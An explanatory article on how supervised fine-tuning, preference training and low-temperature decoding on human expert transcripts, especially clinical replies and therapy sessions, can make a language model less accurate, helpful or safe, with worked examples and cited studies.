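# When fine-tuning on human expert transcripts makes a language model worse

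## What training on expert transcripts involves

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model, usually on a smaller and more specialised body of text. Developers who build assistants for medicine, psychotherapy and similar work often fine-tune on expert transcripts, which are records of what practitioners wrote or said on the job, such as replies to patients, therapy sessions and radiology reports. They hope the model will acquire some of the practitioners' competence. Sometimes it does, but in several documented cases the trained model was less accurate, less helpful or less safe than the general model it started from, or than another general model that had not been specialised. Explaining those cases requires knowing what the training rewards and what transcripts leave out.

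### From pretraining to a general assistant

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting model has learned a great deal but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, compares a pretrained model with an assistant on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, funding for faith-based organisations and the calendar for 2009. The assistant, Tülu 3 405B, answered in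 two sentences and stopped.

Turning the one kind of model into the other is called post-training. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe began with roughly 10,000 example answers, mostly written by people, then used human comparisons between pairs of answers, and ended with reinforcement learning. Recent recipes have many more rounds. The result is a generalist model, an assistant trained for all subjects rather than one profession.

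Fine-tuning on expert transcripts can start from a model that was only pretrained or from one already trained as an assistant. "Base model" here means the model before this fine-tuning, so each use of the term has to specify which kind it was. The difference matters because only an assistant has a trained habit of giving full and cautious answers that it could lose.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Most projects use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which makes the model more likely to produce given example answers word by word. Each such answer is a demonstration. As Lambert explains, SFT keeps the loss of pretraining (the quantity that training drives down) but leaves the prompt out of the sum, so that the model learns to produce replies and not patients' messages. For a prompt x and an expert's reply made of the words w₁, w₂ and so on, the loss is

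Loss = − Σₜ log p(wₜ | x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The loss on a transcript is calculated by taking the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each of the expert's words, given the prompt and the words before it, then adding up the logarithms and changing the sign. If the model gave every word a probability of 1, the loss would be zero.

A real exchange makes this concrete. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, print a message from a patient whose cough has outlasted a cold and who asks about a flu test or an allergy test. The clinic's reply includes the sentence "No testing needed right now." Treat that sentence as the whole demonstration, and suppose that the model starts with these probabilities, which are invented for the example:

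| Expert's word | Probability before training | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| testing | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| needed | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| right | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| now | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| (full stop) | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Sum | | 6.46 |

Each training step changes the parameters to reduce the summed loss. Nearly half of that loss comes from the first word, because an assistant would more often open with sympathy or an explanation. The word expresses both a clinical decision and a blunt way of announcing it, and the loss doesn't separate the two. The loss also has no term for whether the reply is correct or whether a longer one would have served the patient better. Assigning probability to a different wording with the same meaning doesn't lower it.

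### Preferences, rewards and rubrics

A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, one marked better. For the cough message, the better answer might add safety-net advice, which tells the patient what changes should make them seek help, and where. The worse one might be the bare sentence above. Clinicians do sometimes write safety-net advice. In another reply in the same set, about a muscle relaxant, the clinician asks the patient to get in touch if new leg weakness appears. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. They also give a reason to want more than imitation, which is that a model should know about a misconception half of all people hold without asserting it in half of its answers.

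Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, meaning a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. The loss for one pair is

Loss = − log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y₊ the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to a whole answer. π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before DPO began, usually taken after SFT. Each ratio measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's probability. The developer sets β, which controls how strongly the method holds the model to the reference, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range 0 to 1. At the start both ratios equal 1, the bracket is zero, σ gives one half and the loss is 0.69.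 The loss falls as the preferred answer's ratio rises relative to the rejected one's, and pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get more weight.

However, only the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' probabilities matters. Lambert points out that in practice both probabilities can fall, with the rejected answer's falling faster, and that some of the freed probability may go to answers that nobody compared.

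In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to a prompt, a grader scores each, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a reward model fitted to preference pairs, or it may score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written or checked by experts. Lambert reprints a prompt for writing science rubrics that specifies 7 to 20 criteria per question, with weights of 1 to 5 for what a good answer should contain and negative weights for common pitfalls. A medical rubric in this format could give five points for naming the signs that need same-day care, however they are worded. Experts then contribute judgments about answers instead of text for the model to copy. Lambert reports gains from rubrics in scientific reasoning and factuality.

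On-policy data is text produced by the model being trained, and reinforcement learning normally uses it. Expert transcripts are off-policy because somebody else wrote them, and DPO pairs can be either. The distinction matters for forgetting because an update on the model's own answers shifts probability among outputs that were already fairly likely, while a transcript can be far from anything the model would have produced, and every training step pulls the model towards it. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which models learned street navigation with compass directions and were then tested with left and right. Accuracy per step started at 80.8%, and it rose to 91.8% after reinforcement learning but fell to 1.3% after SFT. Medical conversation does not change its rules so abruptly, so this result can't be used to predict the size of any drop there. But Shenfeld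 and colleagues (2026), whose work Lambert also covers, traced the advantage of reinforcement learning to its on-policy data and found no discernible effect from its penalties on wrong answers.

### Greedy and low-temperature decoding

Training sets the probability a model assigns to each possible next token, and a decoding procedure uses these probabilities to generate text. It can draw each token at random according to its probability or favour the likelier ones. The usual control is the temperature T, which replaces each probability p with one proportional to p^(1/T). A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the likelier tokens. Greedy decoding, the limit as T approaches zero, always picks the most probable token.

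If 60% of the doctors in the training data send a certain kind of patient to urgent care and 40% book an ordinary visit, a model that matches this split when choosing a single token will reproduce it at temperature 1. The split becomes 69 to 31 at temperature 0.5 and 88 to 12 at 0.2, and greedy decoding always picks urgent care. Low temperatures therefore tend to remove independent slips, meaning mistakes that differ from expert to expert and from case to case. But they make a shared error, one that many experts make in the same way, more frequent in the output than it was among the experts if it is the most common answer. Many evaluations run at temperature zero, though Lambert notes that models that reason at length before answering almost always run above it.

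### What a transcript records

Practitioners write quickly and for the specific case. Liu and colleagues cite figures of about an hour and a half a day spent on roughly 150 inbox messages in primary care, or about 36 seconds each. In the nearly 500,000 exchanges they collected at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the median reply was 162 characters long, shorter than the median patient message. Such short replies can work well because the doctor has the chart open, and the patient knows the doctor and can write again the next day.

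Expert transcripts can leave out hidden context, which is information the expert used but did not write down. Liu and colleagues chose test questions that needed little of it, but one reply, to a carrier of a gene for iron overload, still relied on the patient's recent liver results. Reviewers said that a doctor might refill a muscle relaxant by message only under an existing agreement with the patient. Some replies about prescriptions did not name the drug, probably because the record system had already sent the patient the details.

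Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) measured the same gap in hospital documents in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*. They broke physicians' summaries of 200 hospital stays into 33,522 single facts and had a language model look for each one in the earlier notes from the stay. It found support for 18.8%. The remaining facts may still be correct. They may come from a bedside conversation or a decision made on the day of discharge, and a checker that requires direct support will miss some legitimate inferences. Even if it missed many, most of what these physicians wrote would still be unavailable to a model reading the notes.

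Expert transcripts can leave out reasons and exceptions that a textbook would explain to newcomers, because they weren't written to teach. A radiologist writing a report, for example, can leave out whatever the referring doctor already knows.

### What counts as getting worse

A model becomes less accurate if more of its statements or decisions are wrong. It becomes less helpful if its answers do less for the person who asked, for instance because they are too short to act on. It becomes less safe if its answers make harm more likely, whether by missing an emergency, omitting safety-net advice or going along with a dangerous request. A model can get worse in one of these ways without getting worse in the others. For example, the answer "No testing needed right now" may be accurate and still leave a patient at home with a pneumonia that develops the following week.

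Studies compare a tuned model with its own base model, with a different and often stronger generalist model, or with the experts themselves. Only the comparison with its own base model can show that training did harm. A tuned model that loses to a stronger generalist may have started from a weaker base. Liu and colleagues, for example, compared their tuned versions of the open model LLaMA-65B with ChatGPT and with physicians but never with the untuned model, and they suggest that ChatGPT's lead could reflect LLaMA's weakness. Such a result is still useful to a clinic deciding whether to train its own model. A comparison with the experts shows whether the model performs as well as they do, but a model can match its experts and still be worse than it was before training.

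Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, compared models before and after tuning, which can show whether tuning made them worse. They tested two small models that were already assistants, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, before tuning, after SFT and after further tuning with DPO. Accuracy on open-ended medical exam questions rose from 7% to 28% to 36% for Llama, and from 22% to 33% to 40% for Mistral. In sorting patients' messages by urgency, SFT slightly lowered the F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as perfect), from 0.81 to 0.79 and from 0.88 to 0.87. Neither drop was statistically significant. The training answers were exam keys, physicians' labels and summaries by GPT-4, so the study is a good example of a before-and-after comparison but provides little evidence about transcripts.

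Comparing a base model with its tuned version requires equal care in prompting both. According to Lambert, changing the prompt format alone can lower a score from 60% to nearly zero, which could make the base model look incompetent and exaggerate the benefit of tuning.

### Why similarity to the expert's text is not a measure

Many studies score a model by how closely its answer resembles what the expert wrote. ROUGE counts shared words and phrases. BERTScore compares embeddings, which are numerical representations of words in context, so it gives some credit for paraphrase. Word-overlap scores are widely used because they are easy to calculate, according to the review *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025).

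Both scores use the expert's text as the standard, so they can't show whether that text was worth copying. A model that repeats an expert's omission scores higher than one that fills it. The scores are also poor at detecting plain errors. If the expert wrote "No testing needed right now", the opposite advice, "Testing needed right now", shares four words with it and gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.89 out of 1. "You can skip the swab for the moment" gives the same advice as the expert but scores zero because it shares no words with the reference.

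The same thing happens with real models. Liu and colleagues trained one version on clinic replies alone and another on those replies plus longer ones rewritten by ChatGPT. The second had a lower BERTScore against the clinicians' replies (0.83 versus 0.85), but physicians rated it significantly higher for empathy, accuracy and usefulness. In the discharge summaries, Dua and colleagues found that ROUGE-L, a ROUGE variant based on word order, tracked agreement on facts unsupported by the notes more closely than agreement on supported facts. A higher ROUGE-L score may therefore partly reflect chance matches with information the model didn't have.

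The scores are less reliable for some tasks than for others. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) compared them with experts' overall ratings of answers to medical questions. On three English datasets, the average correlation was 0.15 to 0.20 for ROUGE-L and 0.20 to 0.41 for BERTScore, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model acting as judge, reached only 0.37 to 0.43, so BERTScore still has some value. *MEDEC* (2024), a benchmark for finding and correcting mistakes in clinical notes, adopted ROUGE-1 and BERTScore, citing their high correlation with human judgment on clinical texts. But its references are corrections of a known error, so right answers tend to resemble them. A good reply to a worried patient can differ greatly from the reference, and the reference itself may be flawed.

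## Why copying a competent expert can make a model worse

Fine-tuning on expert transcripts can make a model worse even if they contain no mistakes, because the model may not be in a position to say what the expert said. The expert may have looked at something the model cannot see, know facts the model never learned, or be able to handle consequences of the advice that the model can't. Occasional mistakes in the transcripts are a separate problem, and the damage from them can grow very quickly with length.

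### Hidden context

Suppose a clinic trains a model on its doctors' replies to patients who ask about their blood tests. The doctors read the results before replying. In 80% of cases the results are normal, and the doctors write "your labs are fine". In the other 20% they write that a value is abnormal and ask the patient to come in. Their replies are always correct. The transcripts include the questions and replies but not the results, which can't be inferred from the questions.

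The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives each reply a probability equal to its frequency, so a well-trained model gives 80% to the reassuring reply and 20% to the other. It can then sample in those proportions or always pick the likelier reply:

| Share of all patients | Doctors | Model, sampling | Model, always the likelier reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal results, reply raises an alarm | 0% | 16% | 0% |
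| Abnormal results, reply reassures | 0% | 16% | 20% |
| Wrong in total | 0% | 32% | 20% |

Always picking the likelier reply gives fewer errors than sampling, but it reassures every patient with abnormal results, whereas sampling would call back one in five of them.

A general assistant with no access to the results could say that it can't see them, which would be true every time. The doctors never write this, because they can see the results, so training pushes the probability of that answer towards zero. If each reply is treated as a single unit, a model that matches the doctors' 80/20 split has an average loss of 0.50. A model that kept half its probability for "I can't see your results" and split the rest 80/20 would have a loss of 1.19. More transcripts wouldn't help, because they would only make the model's estimate of the 80% more precise. The trained model gives well-calibrated predictions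 of what a doctor would write, but it is a badly calibrated source of information about the patient.

The model can also learn to ask too few questions. A doctor with the chart open has little reason to ask which medicines a patient takes, and a model trained on that doctor's replies will ask just as rarely, even though it has no chart.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, a DeepMind report on using sequence models to act, give the general form of the problem. Write θ for the hidden fact and a for the expert's action. A model that never sees θ learns

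P(a) = Σ_θ P(a | θ) P(θ)

Sampling from the left-hand side has the same effect as drawing a value of θ according to how common it is, then doing what the expert would do after observing that value. In the clinic, that means picking "normal" or "abnormal" at random, weighted by how common each is, and then replying with the assurance of a doctor who has just read the results.

The error can also spread to the rest of the reply. In Ortega and colleagues' smallest example, one box holds a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the one with the prize. A model trained on the expert's choices, without access to the boxes' contents, opens each box half the time. Because the opened box always held the prize in the training data, the model predicts a prize with certainty after its own random choice, when the correct probability is still one half. In the clinic,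 the doctors might follow "your labs are fine" with "stay on the same dose". Once the model has guessed the first sentence, it gives the second a high probability, so it bases a treatment decision on a guess.

Bayes' rule shows where this goes wrong. After an action a and an observation o, the probability of the hidden fact is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor belongs if the expert chose the action, because the expert knew θ and the choice reveals information about it. If the model chose the action without knowing θ, the choice carries no information about θ and the factor should be left out. A language model trained in the ordinary way doesn't treat its own words differently from the expert's, so it keeps the factor.

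Ortega and colleagues simulated the consequences with five slot machines. The best one paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and an expert who knew the best machine chose it 60% of the time. They show three runs of twenty rounds in which the imitator treated its own past choices as evidence. In two of them, it settled on a wrong machine and mostly stayed there despite the poor payouts. In three other runs, it learned only from the payouts and ended up mostly on the best machine every time. These few runs only illustrate the problem, and the mathematics doesn't depend on them.

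Their remedy is to let the model act during training and have the expert, who knows θ, supply the right action at each point the model reaches. They show that a fixed set of transcripts cannot replace this in general, even if it contains every possible interaction. In the clinic, the remedy would solve only part of the problem. A doctor continuing the model's draft would sometimes have to write "actually, your potassium is high" right after "your labs are fine", and the model would learn to rely less on its own first sentence, but it still wouldn't have the lab results when writing that sentence.

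The argument no longer holds when the visible text reveals the hidden fact. If the patient's message quotes the potassium value, the model can reply as the doctor did and for the same reason. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many domains where observations are this rich. A developer can also reduce the problem by including the chart in the prompt, both in training and in use. But it is hard to know what else the doctor relied on. Training gives no warning when something is missing, and the finished model replies fluently either way.

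Direct evidence that hidden context damages language models comes from mathematics, where the hidden context is the solution. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that had already learned to reason at length before answering. On 100 hard problems, it wrote about 13,000 tokens per answer and used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" about 180 times. With the full solution in its prompt, it wrote about 1,900 tokens and used such words 9 times. They then built two training sets of 800 correct answers each, one written with the solution in view and one without, and fine-tuned the same model on each.

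| Test (score out of 100) | Before SFT | After SFT on answers written without the solution | After SFT on answers written with the solution in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8 | 51.0 | 20.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9 | 40.0 | 12.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1 | 87.7 | 57.0 |
| MATH500 | 92.2 | 90.9 | 65.5 |

The model was trained on its own answers, all of them correct, so neither wrong answers nor an unfamiliar author can explain the collapse. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the loss of expressed doubt, because the model learned to write as though it had the solution and stopped going back over its steps. But the answers written with the solution in view were also only about a sixth as long, so this comparison can't separate the effect of less doubt from that of less working. A hidden solution also differs somewhat from a hidden blood result, because enough reasoning can recover the solution.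 The closer parallel is a specialist who recognises a condition at a glance and writes down only the conclusion.

Extra information on the writer's side can also help. In self-distillation, the technique Kim and colleagues studied, a model learns from a copy of itself that has such information. They note that in chemistry this shortened answers and raised scores. They link the difference to how varied the tasks are, because a confident, compressed style works on a narrow range of problems but fails on unfamiliar ones. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the technique, reports that the extra information lowered the scores of models trained to reason at length by up to 17% in relative terms but helped ordinary instruction-tuned models. A model that handles one routine type of message may therefore lose little by learning from a better-informed writer, and may even gain.

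### Facts the model never learned

An expert also uses general knowledge that isn't in any chart. *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) presents an argument about this that John Schulman of OpenAI had made in a talk. If the model has already learned the answer to a factual question, SFT strengthens the link between the question and the answer, and may make the model better at retrieving other facts it has learned. If it hasn't learned the answer, it may simply memorise this one, which does little good or harm. Or it may generalise by learning to give specific answers whether or not anything supports them.

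The Decoder's report on the talk uses the example of a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. The answer, "Solo", is correct, but it teaches a network whose pretraining data didn't include the film to produce a plausible title. A similar case in medical transcripts would be a specialist naming the dose reduction for a rarely used drug. This teaches a model to report the dose if its pretraining data covered the drug; otherwise, the model learns to answer such questions with a number and a unit.

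Whether a transcript does this kind of harm therefore depends on the model as well as the expert. The same replies could be safe for a large model and harmful for a small one. The Decoder points out that the people who write or select the training answers usually don't know what the model has already learned. This means they can't identify and leave out the harmful answers just by reading them.

The model can also have knowledge that the expert lacks. Goldberg describes this for open models trained on a GPT model's outputs. The open model learns to decline questions that the GPT model declined, even if it could have answered them. A family doctor who writes "I'm not sure what this means, let's ask the rheumatologist" is being sensible. But a generalist model may be able to explain the finding, and training on that sentence teaches it to withhold the explanation. Training on a short reply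 similarly teaches a model to leave out warning signs of pneumonia that it could have listed. For strong base models, this problem may matter more than invented facts, because they have more knowledge to withhold and fewer gaps to fill with inventions.

Schulman and Goldberg propose fixing this with reinforcement learning, where invented answers are usually wrong and so score badly. Goldberg suggests a high score for a correct answer, a middling-to-low one for declining and a strongly negative one for an error. For example, if a correct answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and an error scores −9, the model does best to answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. In the blood-test case, "your labs are fine" would score 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, so declining would score higher. The SFT loss contains no such trade-off. But reinforcement learning can only reward responses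 that the model produces, so it can't reward declining if the model never declines. Goldberg therefore suggests some SFT on examples of declining first, but concedes that the model may then decline too often.

The argument depends on the model learning the general practice instead of memorising the fact, and only experiments can show which happens, so Goldberg's claim that it provably holds is too strong. Commenters on the essay objected on similar grounds. One pointed out that fine-tuning all of a model's parameters can add the missing fact, much as pretraining does. Another cited OpenAI's InstructGPT results, in which the SFT model made things up less often than both the pretrained model and the versions that went on to reinforcement learning. A third replied that SFT's advantage over reinforcement learning appeared only at the largest model size.

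The InstructGPT result is evidence against the claim that SFT always makes fabrication worse. It is less relevant to an assistant trained on expert transcripts, because InstructGPT started from a model that was only pretrained and so had no trained caution for SFT to remove. Experiments that measure hallucination after SFT on different writers' answers, covered later, are a better test.

### Skills the model lacks

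*Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, makes the case with the example of a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds in 95% of attempts, taking about 3 seconds, and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

By many natural measures of similarity, the robot copies the person best by failing every time, because the person fails in one attempt out of twenty but never takes 10 seconds to stack the blocks. Slow stacking is the useful behaviour, but these measures don't count it as similar to anything the person does. The SFT loss has the same bias. None of the demonstrations show slow stacking, so moving probability from failing to slow stacking can only raise the loss.

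In advice, the problem is more likely to involve a sequence of steps, where the expert's first step is right only for someone who can do the second. For example, a therapist might challenge a patient about drinking, knowing how to respond if the patient gets angry or goes silent. Suppose the conversation is worth 10 if the therapist handles that reaction well, −10 if it goes badly, and 4 if the therapist opens more gently, which doesn't require that skill. A therapist who succeeds 90% of the time averages 8 from the challenge and is right to choose it. A model that succeeds half the time averages 0 and should open gently. Training on the good therapist's transcript teaches the model to open with the challenge. The transcript also includes the therapist's second step, but only as a response to what that patient said, and the model's patient may say something else.

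One of the responses Christiano considers is to have the person do the task through the machine's own interface, so that the demonstrations respect the machine's limits. For a medical assistant, doctors would write replies using only what the assistant will see, and they couldn't phone the patient the next day. These replies would be better training data than ordinary clinic messages, but somebody would have to pay for them, while clinic messages already exist. Another response is to give up exact imitation and train the model to maximise a rater's score for how well it reproduces the intended behaviour. Christiano considers this sensible but wants to avoid some of the problems with maximisation.

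The essay understates the problem of hidden context. It acknowledges that the person may have information the machine lacks, but argues that the machine can still predict the person's behaviour from what it does see. The blood-test model predicts behaviour this way, and it reassures patients whose results are abnormal.

It is uncertain how far the block-stacking argument applies to text. A language model can produce a doctor's sentence without physical difficulty, and a single exchange may have no second step to get wrong. The argument is stronger for long conversations and for advice that depends on something only a person can do, such as examining an abdomen or noticing that a patient hasn't come back. As models get better at conversation, the gap should narrow because they will follow up better, but the part that comes from having no hands and no clinic will remain.

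### Slips in long outputs

The discussion so far has assumed an expert who makes no mistakes. Real experts do make mistakes, but researchers long believed that imitation was fragile in long tasks even when the expert made none. They worried that a small deviation would take the learner into a situation the expert never faced, where it would have no example to follow and so would deviate further. In the standard analysis, the number of demonstrations needed could grow with the square of the number of steps.

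Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the logarithmic loss used in SFT avoids this. Their result is about policies, meaning rules that give a probability to each possible next action. For a language model the action is a token and the situation, or state, is the text so far. Let n be the number of transcripts, R the largest total reward one output can earn, |Π| the number of policies the model could end up with, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and the expert's policy is one of those the model can represent, then

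expert's expected reward − model's expected reward ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The bound does not depend on the number of steps. With R = 1, a million possible policies and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 transcripts guarantee a gap of at most 0.01, whether each has 20 steps or 2,000. (A neural network has far more than a million possible settings, so this figure only illustrates the formula.) The proof treats each output as a whole. An output that never departs from what the expert would do earns the expert's reward, and one that departs at any step earns at most R less. The loss controls the probability of departing at all, so how far the output strays afterwards doesn't matter.

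Foster and colleagues also proved that querying the expert on the learner's own outputs can't improve on this in general. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between the learner and the expert didn't grow with the length of the task, and small tests on text generation had mostly similar results. If the expert varies between actions in the same state, the gap shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, but querying still has no general advantage.

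These results measure the learner against the expert who produced the data, slips included. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, measure it against what the expert would have done without the slips. Adam Block is an author of both papers, and they don't contradict each other. The later one defines a noisy expert by

π*_η(a | s) = (1 − η) π*(a | s) + η ν(a | s)

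Here a is an action and s is the state. At each step the writer follows the clean policy π* with probability 1 − η, and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution ν. The learner has to recover π* from the noisy actions alone.

If η = 0.02, one step in fifty is noisy on average, and a 200-step transcript has a 0.98²⁰⁰ = 0.0176 probability of containing no noise, so about 1 transcript in 57 is clean. The noisy transcripts can still be useful, since one with a single typo has 199 good steps. The severe result comes from a worst case in which one slip spoils everything after it. For example, two possible experts might behave identically until the last step, with any earlier slip leading to a dead end where both do the same thing. The learner can then tell which expert it is copying only from transcripts that reach the last step without a slip.

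From constructions of this type, Sriraman and colleagues prove a lower bound. For outputs of H steps and a small enough target error ε, there are tasks on which any method that learns from fixed transcripts needs a number of them at least proportional to

ηκ / ((1 − η)^(H+1) · ε)

The error ε is the squared Hellinger distance between the clean expert's output distribution and the trained model's, which is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For any action the clean policies ever take, the noise can make it at most κ times as likely as those policies do, where κ is a constant of at least 1. The exponent matters most, because the factor 1/(1 − η)^(H+1) grows exponentially with the number of steps H. With η = 0.02, the factor is about 58 for 200 steps, 3,300 for 400 and 600 million for 1,000.

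Querying the noisy expert on the model's own outputs removes the exponential. In the algorithm they call NAIL, the current model writes an output, the expert gives an action for every state along the way, and the model updates on those answers. After n rounds the expected error is at most proportional to

H / (1 − η) · √(log|Π| / n)

The number of rounds needed to reach an error of ε therefore grows with H²/ε². Increasing H from 200 steps to 400 multiplies that number by 4 and the lower bound for fixed transcripts by 57. Querying helps because an expert's slip at step 5 now spoils only one answer. The output continues from the model's own token, and the expert can still answer correctly at step 6.

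Both bounds apply even if the learner knows η and ν exactly, which no developer does. When the noise is unknown, Sriraman and colleagues have a guarantee only for an expert whose clean policy is deterministic, and only if α(1 + ρ) < 1, where α is an upper limit on the noise level and ρ is the highest probability the noise gives to any single action. If slips scatter over thousands of different words, ρ is close to 0 and the method tolerates a great deal of noise. If every slip is the same, ρ is 1 and the noise level has to stay below one half. Above one half, the mistake is more common than the right action, and nothing in the data identifies it as a mistake.

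Their main experiment was designed to be close to the worst case. Small models learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out each running sum. The noisy expert replaced a sum with a random digit 20% of the time, and after its first wrong sum, everything it wrote was random. Only about 3 transcripts in 1,000 stayed correct throughout. Models trained on these transcripts with SFT learned nothing, while those trained with the versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. Standard on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model gives feedback on the student's outputs, as in NAIL, also failed. It sampled the student's tokens at random, whereas NAIL took the most likely token, and the student's random errors made the expert's later answers useless. When the expert was clean, models learned fastest with SFT, as Foster and colleagues' theory predicts. At some intermediate lengths, a little noise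 even improved SFT, possibly because it showed the model unusual situations.

A second experiment used grade-school word problems. The student was Gemma3-270M-IT, a very small model that solved 9.1% of them before training, and the teacher was the larger Gemma3-1B-IT. The teacher solved 59.9% at temperature 1, but at temperature 4 it produced near-gibberish and solved none. SFT on the near-gibberish lowered the student's score, while the better version of NAIL still raised it. At temperature 1, which is more relevant to ordinary practice, every method that trained on the student's own outputs clearly beat SFT, although the theory doesn't guarantee this advantage when the expert is clean. Sriraman and colleagues attribute the advantage to the student being too small to represent the teacher's policy.

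Real transcripts are likely to violate several assumptions behind Foster and colleagues' guarantee, including that the model can represent the expert. Hidden context is the most damaging problem. In the blood-test example, the model matches the doctors' replies perfectly, so the distance between the two distributions of text is zero, yet the model is wrong in 32% of cases and the doctors are never wrong. The theorem assumes that the model and the expert act on the same state, and that the reward depends only on that state and the action. Both assumptions fail when the correct reply depends on a chart the model can't see. The theorem also compares the fine-tuned model only with the expert, not with the base model, which may already have given better answers than a hurried doctor.

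The exponential bound for noisy experts is probably too pessimistic about clinical text. It depends on slips derailing everything that follows, and a doctor who mistypes a word usually still gives the right advice. The typical clinic reply at Vanderbilt was perhaps 40 tokens long, and at η = 0.02 about 45% of outputs that short contain no noise. Therapy sessions run to thousands of tokens, but a therapist who says something clumsy can notice the patient's reaction and correct it. The noise model is too optimistic in another respect, because it treats slips as random and equally likely throughout. Doctors make more mistakes in difficult cases and at the end of long shifts, and colleagues with the same training often make the same ones.

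NAIL's querying is also impractical with people because it requires the expert's next action at every step of every output. Doctors can't supply that much feedback, though a teacher model can. They can correct or rate a model's finished drafts, which still gives feedback on text the model actually produces, but Sriraman and colleagues' guarantees don't cover feedback that sparse.

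## Which expert errors a model copies

Low-temperature decoding favours the experts' most common answer, so it tends to remove mistakes that experts make independently and make shared mistakes more frequent. For the same reason, it can remove a good habit that only a minority of experts have.

### Slips, shared errors and minority habits in numbers

Suppose that a clinic trains a model on its doctors' replies to one kind of question. Each doctor gets the diagnosis wrong 30% of the time, but in different ways, so that six wrong diagnoses have a share of 5% each. On treatment, 60% of the doctors prescribe the same outdated drug and 40% prescribe the current one. And 22% of the replies warn about a dangerous side effect. Applying the temperature formula from earlier gives these shares of the model's replies:

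| Content of the reply | Doctors, and model at temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.2 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | 30% | 3% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| Outdated drug | 60% | 69% | 88% | 100% |
| Warning | 22% | 7% | 0.2% | 0% |

With greedy decoding, the model diagnoses better than any of the doctors, but it prescribes the outdated drug to everyone and never gives the warning. Both kinds of harm have occurred in real assistants trained on clinicians' messages, covered later, through a copied choice of antibiotic and the loss of safety-net advice.

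An error can be a model's most likely answer even when most experts don't make it. If 40% of doctors prescribe an outdated drug and the rest divide evenly among three good ones, the outdated drug has twice the share of any alternative. Wording can have the same effect because a language model generates one token at a time. If 30% of replies give the same wrong advice in the same stock phrase, and the 70% that give the right advice are split evenly among four other opening words, the most probable first word is the one that begins the wrong advice.

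A greedy model copies what experts do most often in cases that look the same to it. Suppose that 20% of patients are at high risk from the side effect and their messages make this clear. If doctors warn 90% of these patients and 5% of everyone else, they warn 22% of patients overall, but the model will warn every high-risk patient and nobody else, which is arguably better than what the doctors do. If the warning instead depends only on which doctor replies, the model can't predict it from the message, and at the same 22% rate it will warn nobody.

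### Chess models that outplayed their sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model can do better than every expert it learned from. They assume k experts who are equally likely to answer any given input. If fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to input x, a model that fits unlimited data perfectly learns the average

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

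At temperature 1, the model's expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards, so it can't exceed the best expert's. At a low enough temperature, the model outperforms the best expert if and only if always choosing the most probable answer would.

"Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Experts That Train Them" proves that a model sampled at low temperature outperforms its experts in two cases. In the first, a single expert answers at random with probability ρ and is otherwise right. With ten possible answers and ρ = 0.9, the expert gives the right answer with probability 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 and each wrong answer with probability 0.09. A model that learns these probabilities and always picks the most likely answer is always right, while the expert is right 19% of the time. In the second case, each expert knows one field and answers at random outside it, and the test covers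 at least two of the fields. In both cases, the errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers, so the right answer remains the most likely. If most experts give the same wrong answer, lowering the temperature makes the model worse because it picks that answer more often.

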